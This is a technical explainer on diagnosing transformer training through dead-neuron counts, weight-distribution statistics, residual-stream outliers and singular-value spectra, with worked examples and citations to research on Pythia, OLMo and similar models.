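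The unchanged loss means either that the model didn't need the extra neurons or that they learned nothing useful. The dead-neuron count can't show which, because a neuron counts as living if it fires once in a million tokens, and fresh noise at every step could cause that by itself. To find out, one would have to follow the revived neurons after reinitialisation stops, or mask them and see whether the loss rises.

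### How an optimiser can starve neurons

Neurons can also die when there is no penalty, because the optimiser gives them very small updates. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens with Muon, an optimiser that has become popular for training large language models. Muon takes a running average of each weight matrix's gradients, called the momentum, and rescales it so that all its principal directions have the same strength.

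The up and gate projections each have one row per neuron, and usually more rows than columns. Muon makes the directions equal in such a matrix, but not the rows. Here is a small example with three neurons and two inputs:

```
             momentum         Muon's update
neuron 1    3.00  0.00         1.00  0.00
neuron 2    0.00  1.00         0.00  1.00
neuron 3    0.00  0.01         0.00  0.01
```

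Neurons 1 and 2 get equally large updates, although one had three times the gradient of the other. Neuron 3 had a small gradient and gets an update only a hundredth as large. Its update would be very different with Adam, which scales each weight's update separately.

The general argument uses the matrix's singular value decomposition, M = P Σ Qᵀ, where Σ contains the strengths of the principal directions. Muon's update is P Qᵀ, apart from the learning rate. Neuron i's row of the momentum has length ‖P_i Σ‖, and its row of the update has length ‖P_i‖. If σ is the smallest strength in Σ, then

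```
length of neuron i's update ≤ (length of its momentum row) / σ
```

Unless σ is very small, a neuron with small gradients therefore gets small updates. It learns slowly, contributes little and keeps getting small gradients. The squared length ‖P_i‖² is called the row's leverage. With m neurons and n inputs, the average leverage is n/m.

In models that Dewulf and colleagues trained with Muon, the neurons split into two groups, one with leverage near the average and one with leverage near zero. This pattern hardly changed after some early instability. In a model with squared ReLU, the neurons with the lowest leverage collapsed early and never recovered. When the researchers rescaled the rows of Muon's update to equal length, the dead neurons disappeared, and validation loss in a 340-million-parameter model fell from 2.591 to 2.561. Their own optimiser, Aurora, alternates between equalising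 the rows and equalising the directions, so that the update nearly satisfies both conditions.

This shows that the form of the update can cause neurons to die, but the benefit of keeping them alive is less clear. At 1.1 billion parameters, equalising the rows alone gave a slightly lower average benchmark score than Muon, 55.5 against 56.0. Aurora reached 57.2, but most of its gain came from one benchmark, MMLU. Aurora also computes the directions more accurately than simple row scaling, so its advantage can't all be credited to keeping neurons alive.

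To look for the same problem in published models, Dewulf and colleagues froze the weights, accumulated gradients over 1,000 steps and checked the neurons every 100 steps. They counted a neuron in a gated block as dead if it met both of these criteria:

- Its leverage was below 1% of the average in both the up and gate projections.
- Its root-mean-square activation was below 5% of the layer's median.

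Leverage is a squared length, so the first criterion means that the neuron's update is less than a tenth of the usual length. Both criteria are necessary because some neurons in later layers had low leverage but large activations, and these still contribute to the output. The two criteria together can still misclassify a useful neuron that rarely fires. A neuron that fires with strength 1 on one token in 10,000 has a root-mean-square activation of 0.01, while one that fires with the same strength on one token in 10 has 0.32. If the second is typical of the layer, the first falls below the 5% limit, and it may also have small gradients because it fires so rarely.

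In Rnj-1, a model with 8.3 billion parameters, about 5,630 of 524,288 neurons (1.1%) met both criteria. They were concentrated in the early layers, and the share stayed below 0.1% after layer ten. In Laguna-XS.2, a mixture-of-experts model with one ordinary MLP at the start, about 2,340 of that MLP's 8,192 neurons (28.6%) were dead. The experts did not have this problem. Each expert has fewer neurons than inputs, and Muon gives every row of a matrix with that shape an equal update.

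Nearly all the dead neurons in each model were dead on all four samples of web text, code and mathematics, so they probably weren't specialised for one of these kinds of text. Dewulf and colleagues call the results preliminary, partly because they couldn't follow the neurons through training. They also had no matching model trained with another optimiser. Meta trained OPT with AdamW, a version of Adam, and OPT's early layers had far more silent neurons, so finding dead neurons in early layers doesn't show that Muon caused them.

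### Comparing the causes

The evidence is strongest for the activity penalty and the optimiser, because when researchers changed either one, the number of dead neurons changed too. Cetin and colleagues also found that delaying the penalty prevented most deaths, which strongly suggests that the penalty was responsible.

A high learning rate could plausibly kill neurons, but the evidence for this is weaker. If a layer's inputs are similar across tokens, a single large update can make u · x negative on all of them. Wild and Anderson compared peak learning rates and found mixed results across layers. Sokar and colleagues found more dormant neurons when agents made more updates per piece of experience, but this changes the number of updates, not their size. A direct test would restart a run from just before a wave of deaths and continue it twice on the same batches, once with the original learning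 rate and once with a lower one.

Initialisation is the cause with the least evidence. Dewulf and colleagues only suspect that the scale of the initial weights affects how many neurons die. Scale can't directly silence a ReLU neuron that has no bias, because multiplying its weights u by a positive number doesn't change the sign of u · x. It can still matter indirectly, since an update of a given size is more likely to change the sign if the starting weights are small. Some neurons are silent before training begins, so a count at step 0 is needed to separate them from neurons that training switched off.

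The causes can also act together. Cetin and colleagues raised the learning rate to its peak over the first 600 steps, while the penalty was already active and neurons were dying, so we can't tell from the timing alone how much the learning rate and the penalty each contributed. The table below gives a likely cause for each pattern and a check that could rule it out.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
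|---|---|---|
| Silent in one batch but active on the probe set | The neuron fires rarely | Record the time since it last fired |
| Silent on some sources of text only | The neuron is specialised | Compare counts for each source |
| Silent at step 0, mostly in deeper layers | Inputs are too similar across tokens | Look for revivals at the next checkpoints |
| Many neurons fall silent within a few steps | A very large update | Restart from the last checkpoint with a lower learning rate |
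| Dead neurons rise and density collapses early in a run with an activity penalty | The penalty started too early or is too strong | Delay or reduce it, then compare the loss as well as the count |
| Weak activations and tiny updates in both the up and gate projections under Muon | Uneven row updates | Plot leverage, then equalise the rows in a short run |
| Dormancy jumps whenever the training targets change | Changing targets | Hold the targets fixed in a branch of the run |
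| Small gradient but large activations | The neuron has finished learning | Mask it and measure the loss |
| A ReLU neuron looks silent, but the loss gives its weights a gradient on the same tokens | The log reads the wrong value | Check where the code records h |

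## Summarising the distributions of weights and residual-stream values

Weight statistics, unlike a dead-neuron count, don't depend on the probe set. A model has too many weights to inspect individually, so a log summarises their distribution. These summaries can show whether a matrix has grown, how far it has moved and whether a few weights have become much larger than the rest. They can also suggest changes that never happened, often because someone combined matrices with different scales.

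### What to record for each matrix and neuron

For a matrix W with n weights, it makes sense to record:

- **Norm:** the square root of the sum of squared weights, divided by √n. This is the root mean square (RMS), which allows comparisons between matrices of different sizes.
- **Distance from initialisation:** ‖W − W₀‖ / ‖W₀‖, where W₀ is the matrix at step 0, along with the cosine between W and W₀.
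- **Quantiles:** the median, 90th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles of the absolute weights, and the maximum.
- **Share near zero:** the share of weights with an absolute value below, say, a tenth of the RMS.
- **Excess kurtosis:** calculated with the formula below.

Distance and cosine are best reported together, because distance alone doesn't distinguish a change in size from a change in direction. A matrix that doubles in size without changing direction and one that keeps its size but turns by 60 degrees both have a relative distance of 1 from the start, but the cosine is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

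With m as the mean weight, the formula for kurtosis is:

```
excess kurtosis = mean of (w − m)^4 / (mean of (w − m)^2)^2 − 3
```

Excess kurtosis is 0 for a Gaussian distribution, 1.2 for a logistic one and 3 for a Laplace one. Some papers don't subtract 3, so their value for a Gaussian is 3.

Kurtosis depends on the fourth power of each weight's deviation from the mean, so a single weight can dominate it. An MLP matrix in Pythia-70m has 1,048,576 weights. If all but one came from a Gaussian and the last was 37 standard deviations from zero, the excess kurtosis would be about 1.8, which is higher than that of a logistic distribution.

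A quantile-quantile (QQ) plot can distinguish these two cases. It plots the sorted weights against the values expected at the same ranks in a Gaussian sample. Gaussian weights form a straight line. One extreme weight adds a point far from the line, while logistic weights bend away from it gradually at both ends.

### How pooling imitates heavy tails

Pooling weights with different variances can produce positive excess kurtosis even when no group has heavy tails. Suppose half the weights come from a Gaussian with variance 1 and half from a Gaussian with variance 9, both with mean zero. The mean fourth power of a zero-mean Gaussian is three times its squared variance, which is 3 for the first half and 243 for the second. The pooled weights have a mean fourth power of 123 and a variance of 5, so their excess kurtosis is 123/25 − 3 = 1.92.

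Other measures have the same problem:

| Measure | Gaussian | Logistic | Laplace | The two Gaussians pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share below a tenth of the RMS | 8.0% | 9.0% | 13.2% | 11.8% |
| 90th percentile / median of absolute weights | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 99.9th percentile / median of absolute weights | 4.9 | 6.9 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| RMS / mean absolute weight | 1.25 | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.40 |
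| Excess kurtosis | 0 | 1.2 | 3 | 1.92 |

By every measure in the table, the pooled weights look less Gaussian than logistic ones do.

*A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (Ding, 2026) found that weights in the MLP input matrices of Pythia-160m started with 3.8 times the standard deviation of those in the output matrices, because the training code initialises them differently. Training reduced such ratios towards 1.2 across the Pythia family. If both matrices stayed exactly Gaussian, pooling them would give an excess kurtosis of 2.3 at step 0 and 0.1 once the ratio reached 1.2. The tails would appear to get lighter even though only the scales had changed.

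Pooling weights within one matrix can also mislead. If half of the neurons have weights three times as large as the other half, the matrix's excess kurtosis is again 1.92. To check for this, one can rescale every neuron's weights to the same RMS and recalculate the excess kurtosis. If it falls close to zero, the neurons differ in overall size. If it stays high, some neurons have a few unusually large weights. A log should therefore also include the length of each neuron's input and output weight vectors, and of its gate vector if it has one.

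### How Pythia's weights changed shape

Conjecture's 2023 study covered Pythia models with 19 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The weights that produce the queries, keys and values in attention started out Gaussian and became roughly logistic rather suddenly near step 20,000. MLP weights changed within the first few thousand steps and had settled by step 20,000. The attention output matrices stayed mostly Gaussian throughout.

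Conjecture suggested that the logistic shape might suit text, where a few words are very common and most are rare. But the attention output matrices didn't change shape despite training on the same text, so the data can't be the whole explanation. No standard distribution fitted well in Conjecture's QQ plots. The bulk of the weights looked mostly Gaussian, while the extreme tails were heavier than those of a logistic distribution or even a power law.

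The end of the learning-rate warm-up, which Conjecture suspected as the cause, can't explain the changes near step 20,000, at least in Pythia-160m. *When Flat Minima Fail* (Armstrong, 2026) reports that the model's warm-up lasted 1,430 steps and that its learning rate was still 91% of the peak at step 30,000.

Armstrong also measured excess kurtosis at 16 checkpoints of Pythia-160m. It rose from 1.2 at the start of training to 27.9 around step 87,000, then fell to 3.3 by the end. A single Gaussian matrix would start near zero, but pooling all the attention and MLP matrices at their initial scales would give about 1.7, so pooling could explain the starting value. In the final checkpoint of the same model, Ding found an excess kurtosis of 104 in the most extreme layer. A single value for the whole model can therefore be far from the value in an individual layer.

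Armstrong wanted to find out why the model became harder to compress. Rounding its weights to 16 levels raised perplexity by 12.7% at step 77,000 and by 517% at the end of training. Armstrong ruled out an accumulation of outlier weights as the cause because kurtosis fell during most of this increase. The fall is evidence against a general growth in heavy tails, but the spacing between the levels depends on the largest and smallest weights in each group, which kurtosis across whole layers doesn't measure.

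### Why norms rise and fall

Conjecture found that the norms of the MLP matrices rose quickly, peaked between steps 20,000 and 40,000, and then declined. The decline was smaller in larger models, and in the 1.3-billion-parameter model the norms seemed to level off instead.

Conjecture hypothesised that the weights start out smaller than the network needs, so training enlarges them at first, and that once the network has found useful representations, weight decay shrinks the weights while the rest of training preserves performance. Conjecture also suggested that some of the lost scale may move into the normalisation layers' parameters, which weight decay typically leaves alone. The norm of an MLP matrix can therefore fall without changing what the network computes.

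A rough calculation with Ding's figures supports a role for weight decay. At each step, the optimiser shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay coefficient. If the learning rate had stayed at its peak for all 143,000 steps, decay alone would have shrunk a weight to 24% of its original size in Pythia-70m but only to 84% in Pythia-6.9B. The actual effect was smaller because the learning rate declined. Ding found that the typical size of attention output weights fell by 46% from its peak in Pythia-70m but was still rising at the end of training in Pythia-6.9B.

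However, the learning rate also affects how much the gradients enlarge the weights, and the smaller models had higher peak rates. A better test would branch a run near the peak in norm and continue it with and without weight decay, using the same learning rates. Ding places the peak for the attention output weights near step 10,000 and links it to the end of warm-up, but the plot has only five checkpoints, at steps 0, 1, 1,000, 10,000 and 143,000, so the true peak could be anywhere between steps 1,000 and 143,000.

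In OLMo 7B 0724, by contrast, Merrill found that average weight size declined throughout pretraining, although he had earlier found that norms grew in T5. He lists weight decay, the learning-rate schedule, the optimiser and model size as possible reasons. Weight decay could plausibly explain the difference from Pythia, since Ding gives a coefficient of 0.1 for the original OLMo 7B and 0.01 for Pythia.

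### How far the weights move

Weights can move a long way even when their overall distribution hardly changes. Ding compared the first and last checkpoints of 360 matrices from five Pythia models. In 347 of them, the distance from initialisation was greater than the initial norm. The median cosine similarity to the initial matrix ranged from 0.03 to 0.47, depending on model size and matrix type.

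The output matrices of the attention and MLP blocks kept the least of their original direction, with median cosines of 0.03 to 0.09. They didn't necessarily learn more than the input matrices, because they started smaller. In Pythia-410m, the MLP input weights started 7.6 times as large as the output weights. If training added a change as large as the initial input matrix to both matrices, at right angles to each one's original weights, the cosine would be 0.71 for the input matrix and 0.13 for the output matrix.

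In Pythia-160m, the weights turned gradually away from their starting directions throughout training. After 56% of training, their cosine similarity with the final weights was already about 0.80 to 0.94. Logging only norms would not capture most of this movement.

### Outlier weights in OLMo

Merrill used two measures to look for unusually large weights in OLMo:

```
max-sparsity  = largest absolute weight / median absolute weight
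norm-sparsity = RMS of the weights / mean absolute weight
```

Neither measure counts zeros or near-zeros, so the names can mislead. Norm-sparsity is 1 when all weights have the same absolute value and 1.25 for a Gaussian. Max-sparsity depends on sample size, so it should be compared only between sets with equal numbers of weights. For Gaussian weights, it is typically about 7 in a sample of a million and 8.5 in a sample of 100 million.

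Max-sparsity rose during pretraining, meaning that the largest weights moved away from the typical ones. Outside the embedding layer, norm-sparsity fell at first and began to rise only after 40,000 steps. Merrill suggests that training shrank many weights that had started out large. If the measurement pooled matrices with different initial scales, the fall could also have come from those scales converging. Measuring each matrix separately would distinguish these explanations.

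### Whether the Weibull fit adds anything

Ding proposes summarising each matrix with a Weibull distribution, fitted to the absolute weights. It has a scale λ and a shape k:

```
share of weights below x = 1 − exp(−(x/λ)^k)
```

Rearranging and taking logarithms turns this into a straight line:

```
ln(−ln(1 − share below x)) = k × ln x − k × ln λ
```

One drops the smallest and largest 10% of the weights, fits a line to the rest and gets k from its slope. Gaussian weights give k = 1.205 and a λ of 0.89 standard deviations. Logistic weights give a k of about 1.16, and Laplace weights give exactly 1.

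In the five Pythia models, the typical k for the MLP and attention output matrices stayed close to 1.205 at the plotted checkpoints and ended between 1.184 and 1.203. For the combined QKV matrices, it ended between 1.05 and 1.18. This agrees with Conjecture's finding that QKV weights change shape and attention output weights mostly don't. But by this measure, the MLP weights are closer to Gaussian than logistic. The two sets of results can still be compatible, since Conjecture saw the largest departures in the tails, which Ding's fit leaves out.

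Ding tested whether k is more informative than simpler measures. The table shows four of them, where MAD is the median absolute deviation from the median and IQR is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles:

| Measure of the absolute weights | Separation of query and key matrices from other types, in standard deviations | Relative spread among ordinary MLP matrices | Robust z-score of nine unusual MLP matrices |
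|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull k | 1.76 | 0.9% | 69–75 |
| MAD / median | 1.68 | 1.1% | 23–57 |
| IQR / median | 0.23 | 1.2% | 64–72 |
| Excess kurtosis | 0.10 | 192% | 2.4–3.2 |

Kurtosis, which Ding calculates for the signed weights, does badly on all three tests, but MAD divided by the median does well on all of them and needs no fitted distribution. The last test also favours k, because Ding identified the nine matrices by their low k. The scale λ adds little for most MLP matrices. When k is constant, λ is nearly proportional to the norm, but unlike the norm, it isn't affected by a few outliers.

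The fit can't replace the tail measurements. In Pythia-70m, the largest weight grew from 9.8 times the 99th percentile at step 5,000 to 14.3 times at the end. Over the same period, k for the pooled MLP and attention output weights changed only from 1.18 to 1.17. Logging quantiles, the maximum and kurtosis would cover both the bulk and the tails.

The nine unusual matrices show why measurements of individual neurons are also useful. They came from the first three layers of Qwen2.5-7B, where many weights were extremely small. In one layer, Ding traced much of this group to 5,031 neurons (26.6% of the total) with small weights in the gate, up and down projections. The lengths of the neurons' weight vectors would make this pattern obvious, but it has little effect on kurtosis. Setting 26.6% of a Gaussian matrix's weights to zero raises its excess kurtosis only from 0 to 1.1.

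These neurons probably add little to the residual stream, because all three of their weight vectors are small. They may be unused capacity, like many of the silent neurons in OPT's early layers. To confirm this, one would have to measure their activations, or remove them and check the loss.

### Detecting outliers in the residual stream

Conjecture found that outliers were much more extreme in the residual stream than in the weights. A common way to detect such outliers is to calculate the excess kurtosis of the values in each token's vector, then average it over many tokens.

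In their work on privileged bases, Elhage and colleagues explain why the excess kurtosis should be zero if no axis is special. Each feature would then have a random direction. The coordinates of a random direction in a large space look like independent draws from a Gaussian, and a sum of Gaussians is also Gaussian. As a check, they randomly rotated the recorded vectors, and the excess kurtosis fell almost exactly to zero. However, a value of zero doesn't prove that no axis is special, because features with Gaussian values could also produce it.

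The result also depends on whether kurtosis is computed across coordinates, to detect unusual coordinates, or across tokens, to detect unusual tokens. Suppose a vector has 1,000 coordinates, of which 999 are draws from a standard Gaussian and one is 100 on every token. The excess kurtosis across its coordinates is about 820, but the large coordinate has no outliers across tokens because its value never changes.

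Averaging can hide outliers that occur on only a few tokens. If only the first of 1,024 tokens has the large value, the average falls from 820 to 0.8, so a log should record the first token separately. Width also matters, because the excess kurtosis of a single vector can't be much higher than its number of coordinates, so a value close to the maximum in a narrow model can be far below it in a wide one.

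### How residual-stream outliers grow

The most extreme outliers are called massive activations. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) tracked them in nine Pythia models by dividing the largest absolute value in each layer's output by the median. The models had none at initialisation. By the end of training, the highest ratio was 83 in the model with 14 million parameters, 2,350 in the one with 1.4 billion and 3,200 in the one with 12 billion.

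In the first few and last few layers, the ratio usually peaked within 60,000 steps and then declined. In the middle layers, it kept rising roughly with the logarithm of the step number. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues fitted both patterns with one five-parameter curve, which explained 98% of the variation on average. They take the peaks as evidence of two stages of learning, but a flexible curve can fit smooth data well without explaining what caused its shape. They used only ten text sequences, although the estimated sampling error was 2%.

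The ratio of the maximum to the median can also rise because the median falls. Conjecture plotted the largest absolute values, which rose rapidly and then declined slowly. In a middle layer, the ratio can rise while the largest values decline if the typical values shrink faster. It is therefore better to store the maximum and the median separately.

Outliers also appear at different depths in different models. In Pythia, Conjecture found almost no outliers in the first two layers, then large, roughly constant ones until the last few layers. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar pattern in LLaMA2-7B, where outliers appear within the second layer and stay nearly constant until layer 30. In OLMo 7B 0724, by contrast, Merrill found the strongest outliers in the embedding layer and the layers just after it. The models themselves probably differ. Merrill's use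 of ratios can't fully explain the discrepancy, because Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues also used a ratio and found the largest values in Pythia's middle layers.

### What causes the outliers

As the first section described, removing Adam kept excess kurtosis near zero in a small model. In larger models, replacing Adam doesn't always keep it that low. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 1.4-billion-parameter models after 100 billion training tokens. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam, 1,575 with Muon for most of the weights but Adam for the embeddings, and 361 with Muon for the embeddings too.

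It fell to 0.04 when they combined Muon with two other changes. One gave each normalisation layer a single scale instead of a separate one for every coordinate. The other added trainable matrices after the embedding and before the final output layer, to spread large values over many coordinates. These results suggest that Adam, the normalisation layers and the embeddings can all contribute.

Other comparisons point to more than one cause. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024), switching from AdamW to SOAP, an optimiser that doesn't scale each weight independently, cut kurtosis from 43.6 to 5.1 in a standard transformer. A design with gated attention had a kurtosis of 4.5 with its default settings.

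*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports values below 10 for models with linear attention and peaks above 30 for Qwen2.5, which uses standard softmax attention. The softmax may contribute, but these models also differ in other ways. Models with 1 to 13 billion parameters trained with *μnit Scaling* (2025), a method for 8-bit arithmetic, also had no outliers in the inputs to their attention and MLP blocks. Standard models of the same sizes did, and the experiments didn't identify the mechanism.

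Elhage and colleagues trained models with random rotations and also looked at the axes that each layer used for its computation. The heavy tails almost disappeared along those axes when every layer had its own rotation, but remained when all layers shared one. Several layers therefore seem to build up the same outlier coordinates, so inspecting one layer's weights may not reveal where the outliers come from.

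### Features or constant biases

A large coordinate could carry a feature or act as a bias, a constant the network adds regardless of the text. Massive activations behave mostly like biases. They tend to occur on the first token or on delimiters such as full stops, and their values barely change between texts. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues cite earlier work in which setting them to zero could make a model fail, while replacing them with their averages could leave it working. In such cases, the network relies on the value being large but not on how it varies.

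This doesn't establish that every outlier coordinate is constant. Some coordinates have large values on many tokens, and Park and colleagues treat these as a separate phenomenon. For each outlier coordinate, one can record the mean and variance by token type and position, then replace its value with the mean and measure the loss. If the loss rises, the variation around the mean matters, and the coordinate may carry one or more features.

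Conjecture argued that outliers probably serve some purpose, because the network reduces them so precisely in the last few layers. That may be true in models that have outliers, but a model can perform about as well with almost none. After training on 100 billion tokens, Park and colleagues' model with almost no outliers averaged 41.4 across ten benchmarks, compared with 41.5 for the model trained with Adam.

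Researchers have linked massive activations to attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of attention despite carrying little meaning. One proposed explanation is that an attention head attends to these tokens when its output wouldn't be useful. The model without outliers still had attention sinks, so sinks don't require massive activations.

A constant coordinate leaves one fewer for features, which matters little in a stream with thousands of coordinates. It can have a larger effect through normalisation, which divides the whole vector by its RMS. In the 1,000-coordinate example, a single value of 100 raises the RMS from 1 to 3.3, so normalisation leaves the other coordinates about 30% as large as they would otherwise be. If the outlier occurs on only a few tokens, the other coordinates shrink only on those tokens.

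## Reading the singular values of weight matrices

A histogram shows how large a matrix's weights are but not how they are arranged, and the arrangement determines what the matrix does to its input. These two matrices have the same histogram, with eight entries of 1 and eight of −1:

```
        A                      B
  1   1   1   1          1   1   1  -1
  1   1   1   1          1  -1   1   1
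 -1  -1  -1  -1         -1  -1   1  -1
 -1  -1  -1  -1          1  -1  -1  -1
```

Matrix A adds up the four input numbers and discards everything else about them. Matrix B keeps all the information and doubles the length of every input vector. Their singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches its input along its principal directions, reflect this difference. They are 4, 0, 0 and 0 for A, and 2, 2, 2 and 2 for B.

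The squared singular values of a matrix add up to the sum of its squared weights, which is 16 here. Rearranging the weights doesn't change this total, only how it is divided among directions. A shuffled copy of the trained matrix is therefore a good control, because it has the same histogram of weights but none of the learned directions. One can then compare the spectra, or full sets of singular values, of the two matrices.

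*Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization (2020)* points out that a heavy-tailed spectrum can come from either correlations between weights or heavy tails in the weights themselves. Shuffling the weights within the matrix separates these causes. In a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of standard Gaussian weights, the largest singular value is about 63. Changing one weight to 100 raises it to about 110, and it stays near 110 after shuffling because the extreme weight has only moved. If a trained matrix has a largest singular value of 110 but its shuffled copy has one of 63, the arrangement of the weights must be responsible.

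That arrangement may just be some neurons having larger weights than others, as in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B. Shuffling the whole matrix also evens out these differences. A second copy, shuffled only within each neuron's weight vector, preserves them and is therefore a stricter control.

### The spectrum of a random matrix

Even a random matrix stretches some directions more than others. The Marchenko-Pastur law, which Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, use as their baseline, gives the expected spread. Take a matrix with N rows and M columns, where N is at least M, and independent weights with mean zero and variance σ². Let Q = N/M, and turn each singular value s into an eigenvalue λ = s²/N. In a large matrix, the eigenvalues have this distribution:

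```
density(λ) = Q / (2πσ²) × √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / λ    between λ₋ and λ₊

λ₊ = σ² (1 + 1/√Q)²        λ₋ = σ² (1 − 1/√Q)²
```

An MLP matrix with 8,192 neurons and 2,048 inputs has Q = 4. If σ is 1, the eigenvalues run from 0.25 to 2.25 and the singular values from 45 to 136, so the matrix stretches some directions three times as much as others even before training. The largest eigenvalue typically varies by only about 0.005 between random matrices of this size, so a value of 2.5 would be clear evidence of structure.

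The choice of σ² affects this test because learned directions add to the variance of the weights. If they account for a fifth of the total squared weight, setting σ² to the variance of all the weights makes the upper edge 25% too high, which can hide weaker learned directions. Martin and Mahoney therefore also estimate the variance after removing the eigenvalues above the edge.

In one experiment, the eigenvalues for a 512 × 512 layer of a small image classifier ranged from 0 to about 3.2 before training. After training, most still formed a bulk of about the same width, but several lay well outside it, the largest at about 7.2. The layer's norm hardly changed, so logging only the norm would not have revealed this change.

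Storing every singular value takes only about 393 kB per checkpoint for a 24-layer model with two such MLP matrices per layer, and one can calculate all the summaries below from the stored values.

### Stable rank and effective rank

The ordinary rank of a matrix is its number of nonzero singular values. In practice almost every trained matrix has full rank, so two softer measures are more useful:

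```
stable rank    = Σ s_i² / (largest s)²
effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i),    where p_i = s_i / Σ s_j
```

Effective rank is the effective number of neurons from the section on activation frequency, applied to singular values. Some papers use squared singular values in p_i instead, which can change the result considerably:

| 100 singular values | Stable rank | Effective rank | Effective rank with squares |
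|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One of 10, 99 of 1 | 2.0 | 88 | 20 |
| One of 20, 99 of 1 | 1.2 | 72 | 4 |
| Ten of 10, 90 of 1 | 10.9 | 57 | 16 |
| One of 10, 49 of 1, 50 of 0 | 1.5 | 40 | 7 |

Stable rank depends mainly on how far the largest singular value exceeds the rest. Effective rank depends on the whole spectrum, so a single dominant direction has less influence on it. In the last row, losing 50 small directions barely changes stable rank but reduces effective rank by more than half. Doubling every entry in the matrix changes neither measure.

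Martin and Mahoney compute the entropy from squared singular values and divide it by the logarithm of the ordinary rank, so their measure runs from 0 to 1. In the 512 × 512 layer, it fell only from about 0.92 to just below 0.91, while stable rank roughly halved because the largest eigenvalue had more than doubled. Both measures should be compared with the shuffled copy instead of the maximum possible rank, because even a random 8,192 × 2,048 matrix, whose maximum rank is 2,048, has a stable rank of only about 910.

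### Fitting a power-law tail

In many larger networks, the spectrum has no clear gap between a random bulk and a few learned directions. Researchers then often fit a power law to the largest eigenvalues, with a density proportional to λ^(−α). A smaller α means a heavier tail. He, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Early-stopping for Transformer model training*, follow a common procedure:

1. Choose the cut-off above which the power law fits best. The measure of fit is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the actual and fitted cumulative distributions.
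2. Estimate the exponent from the n eigenvalues above the cut-off: α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λ_i / cut-off).
3. Compare the likelihood of the power law with that of a rival distribution on the same eigenvalues.

The cut-off can determine the answer. Suppose the eigenvalues actually follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms are Gaussian, and the logarithms have a standard deviation of 1. The formula then gives these exponents for a large sample:

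| Eigenvalues included | Estimated α |
|---|---|
| Top 50% | 2.25 |
| Top 16% | 2.90 |
| Top 2.3% | 3.68 |

A true power law would give the same exponent whatever the cut-off. *Heavy-Tailed Regularization of Weight Matrices in Deep Neural Networks (2023)* estimates the exponent from a number of eigenvalues equal to half the matrix size, while He and colleagues let the cut-off vary, so the two papers' exponents are not directly comparable. Some papers also leave out the 1 in the formula and report the exponent of the cumulative distribution, which is lower by one.

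He and colleagues compare the power law only with an exponential. A better fit than the exponential suggests that the tail is heavier than exponential, but a log-normal tail is too. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022) warns that log-normal and exponential-type distributions can look like straight lines on the logarithmic plots used to identify power laws, and it considers several alternatives. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, report that power laws typically fit poorly to the eigenvalues they examined.

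Estimating α from a small sample of n eigenvalues adds random error with a standard deviation of roughly (α − 1)/√n, or 0.4 for an exponent of 4 estimated from 50 eigenvalues. This is only a guide, because the formula assumes independent values and a matrix's eigenvalues are not independent. A log should at least record the cut-off and n beside every α.

### From random-like to rank collapse

Martin and Mahoney sort spectra into what they call "5+1" phases of training:

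| Phase | Shape of the spectrum |
|---|---|
| Random-like | The Marchenko-Pastur law fits well |
| Bleeding-out | Some eigenvalues lie just beyond the upper edge |
| Bulk and spikes | A few eigenvalues stand clearly apart from the bulk |
| Bulk-decay | The upper edge of the bulk blurs into a tail |
| Heavy-tailed | The spectrum looks closer to a power law than to a random matrix |
| Rank collapse | One or a few eigenvalues dominate and most of the rest are close to zero |

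A network does not have to pass through every phase. The small classifier ended with a bulk and spikes, whereas larger image models such as AlexNet and Inception had heavy tails. Martin and Mahoney interpret the first five phases as increasing self-regularisation, in which training itself restricts the weights much as an explicit penalty on large weights would. They regard rank collapse as too much regularisation, and produced it with an extreme weight penalty.

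In a small version of AlexNet, reducing the batch size from 500 to 2 changed the distribution of singular values in the fully connected layers from random-like to heavy-tailed, and test accuracy rose. Smaller batches make each update noisier and allow more updates per pass through the data, so this result alone doesn't show which of the two produced the heavy tails.

Noise isn't necessary, at least in simple networks. Liu (2026), in *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics*, trained two-layer networks on synthetic data, using the whole dataset for every update. With Adam, a large first update could push one eigenvalue out of the bulk, and a heavy tail developed later. The number of steps this took followed a rough rule:

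```
steps ≈ C × (distance of the first spike from the bulk)^(−0.63) × (input width)^0.77
```

Doubling the distance shortened the wait by about a third, while doubling the width lengthened it by about 70%. The rule explained 68% of the variation among runs that developed a heavy tail. No run using plain gradient descent met Liu's criterion at the settings tested, so heavy tails, like the outlier coordinates in the residual stream, may partly result from the choice of optimiser.

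### The claim that the tail predicts quality

Martin, Mahoney and others argue that α can indicate how good a model is without any test data, which would be useful for models whose training data are secret. According to *SETOL (2025)*, a smaller α tends to go with a better model when α is between 2 and 6, and 2 is a critical value. The reasoning is that the parts of a matrix that help on new data are concentrated in its largest singular directions. Proponents take values above 6 as a sign of too little training and values below 2 as a sign of overfitting.

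In *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) propose three independent sources for the tails: correlations in the data, less randomness in the optimiser late in training, and structure in the matrix's principal directions. They argue that the data can't be the only source, because different architectures trained on the same data don't have similar exponents.

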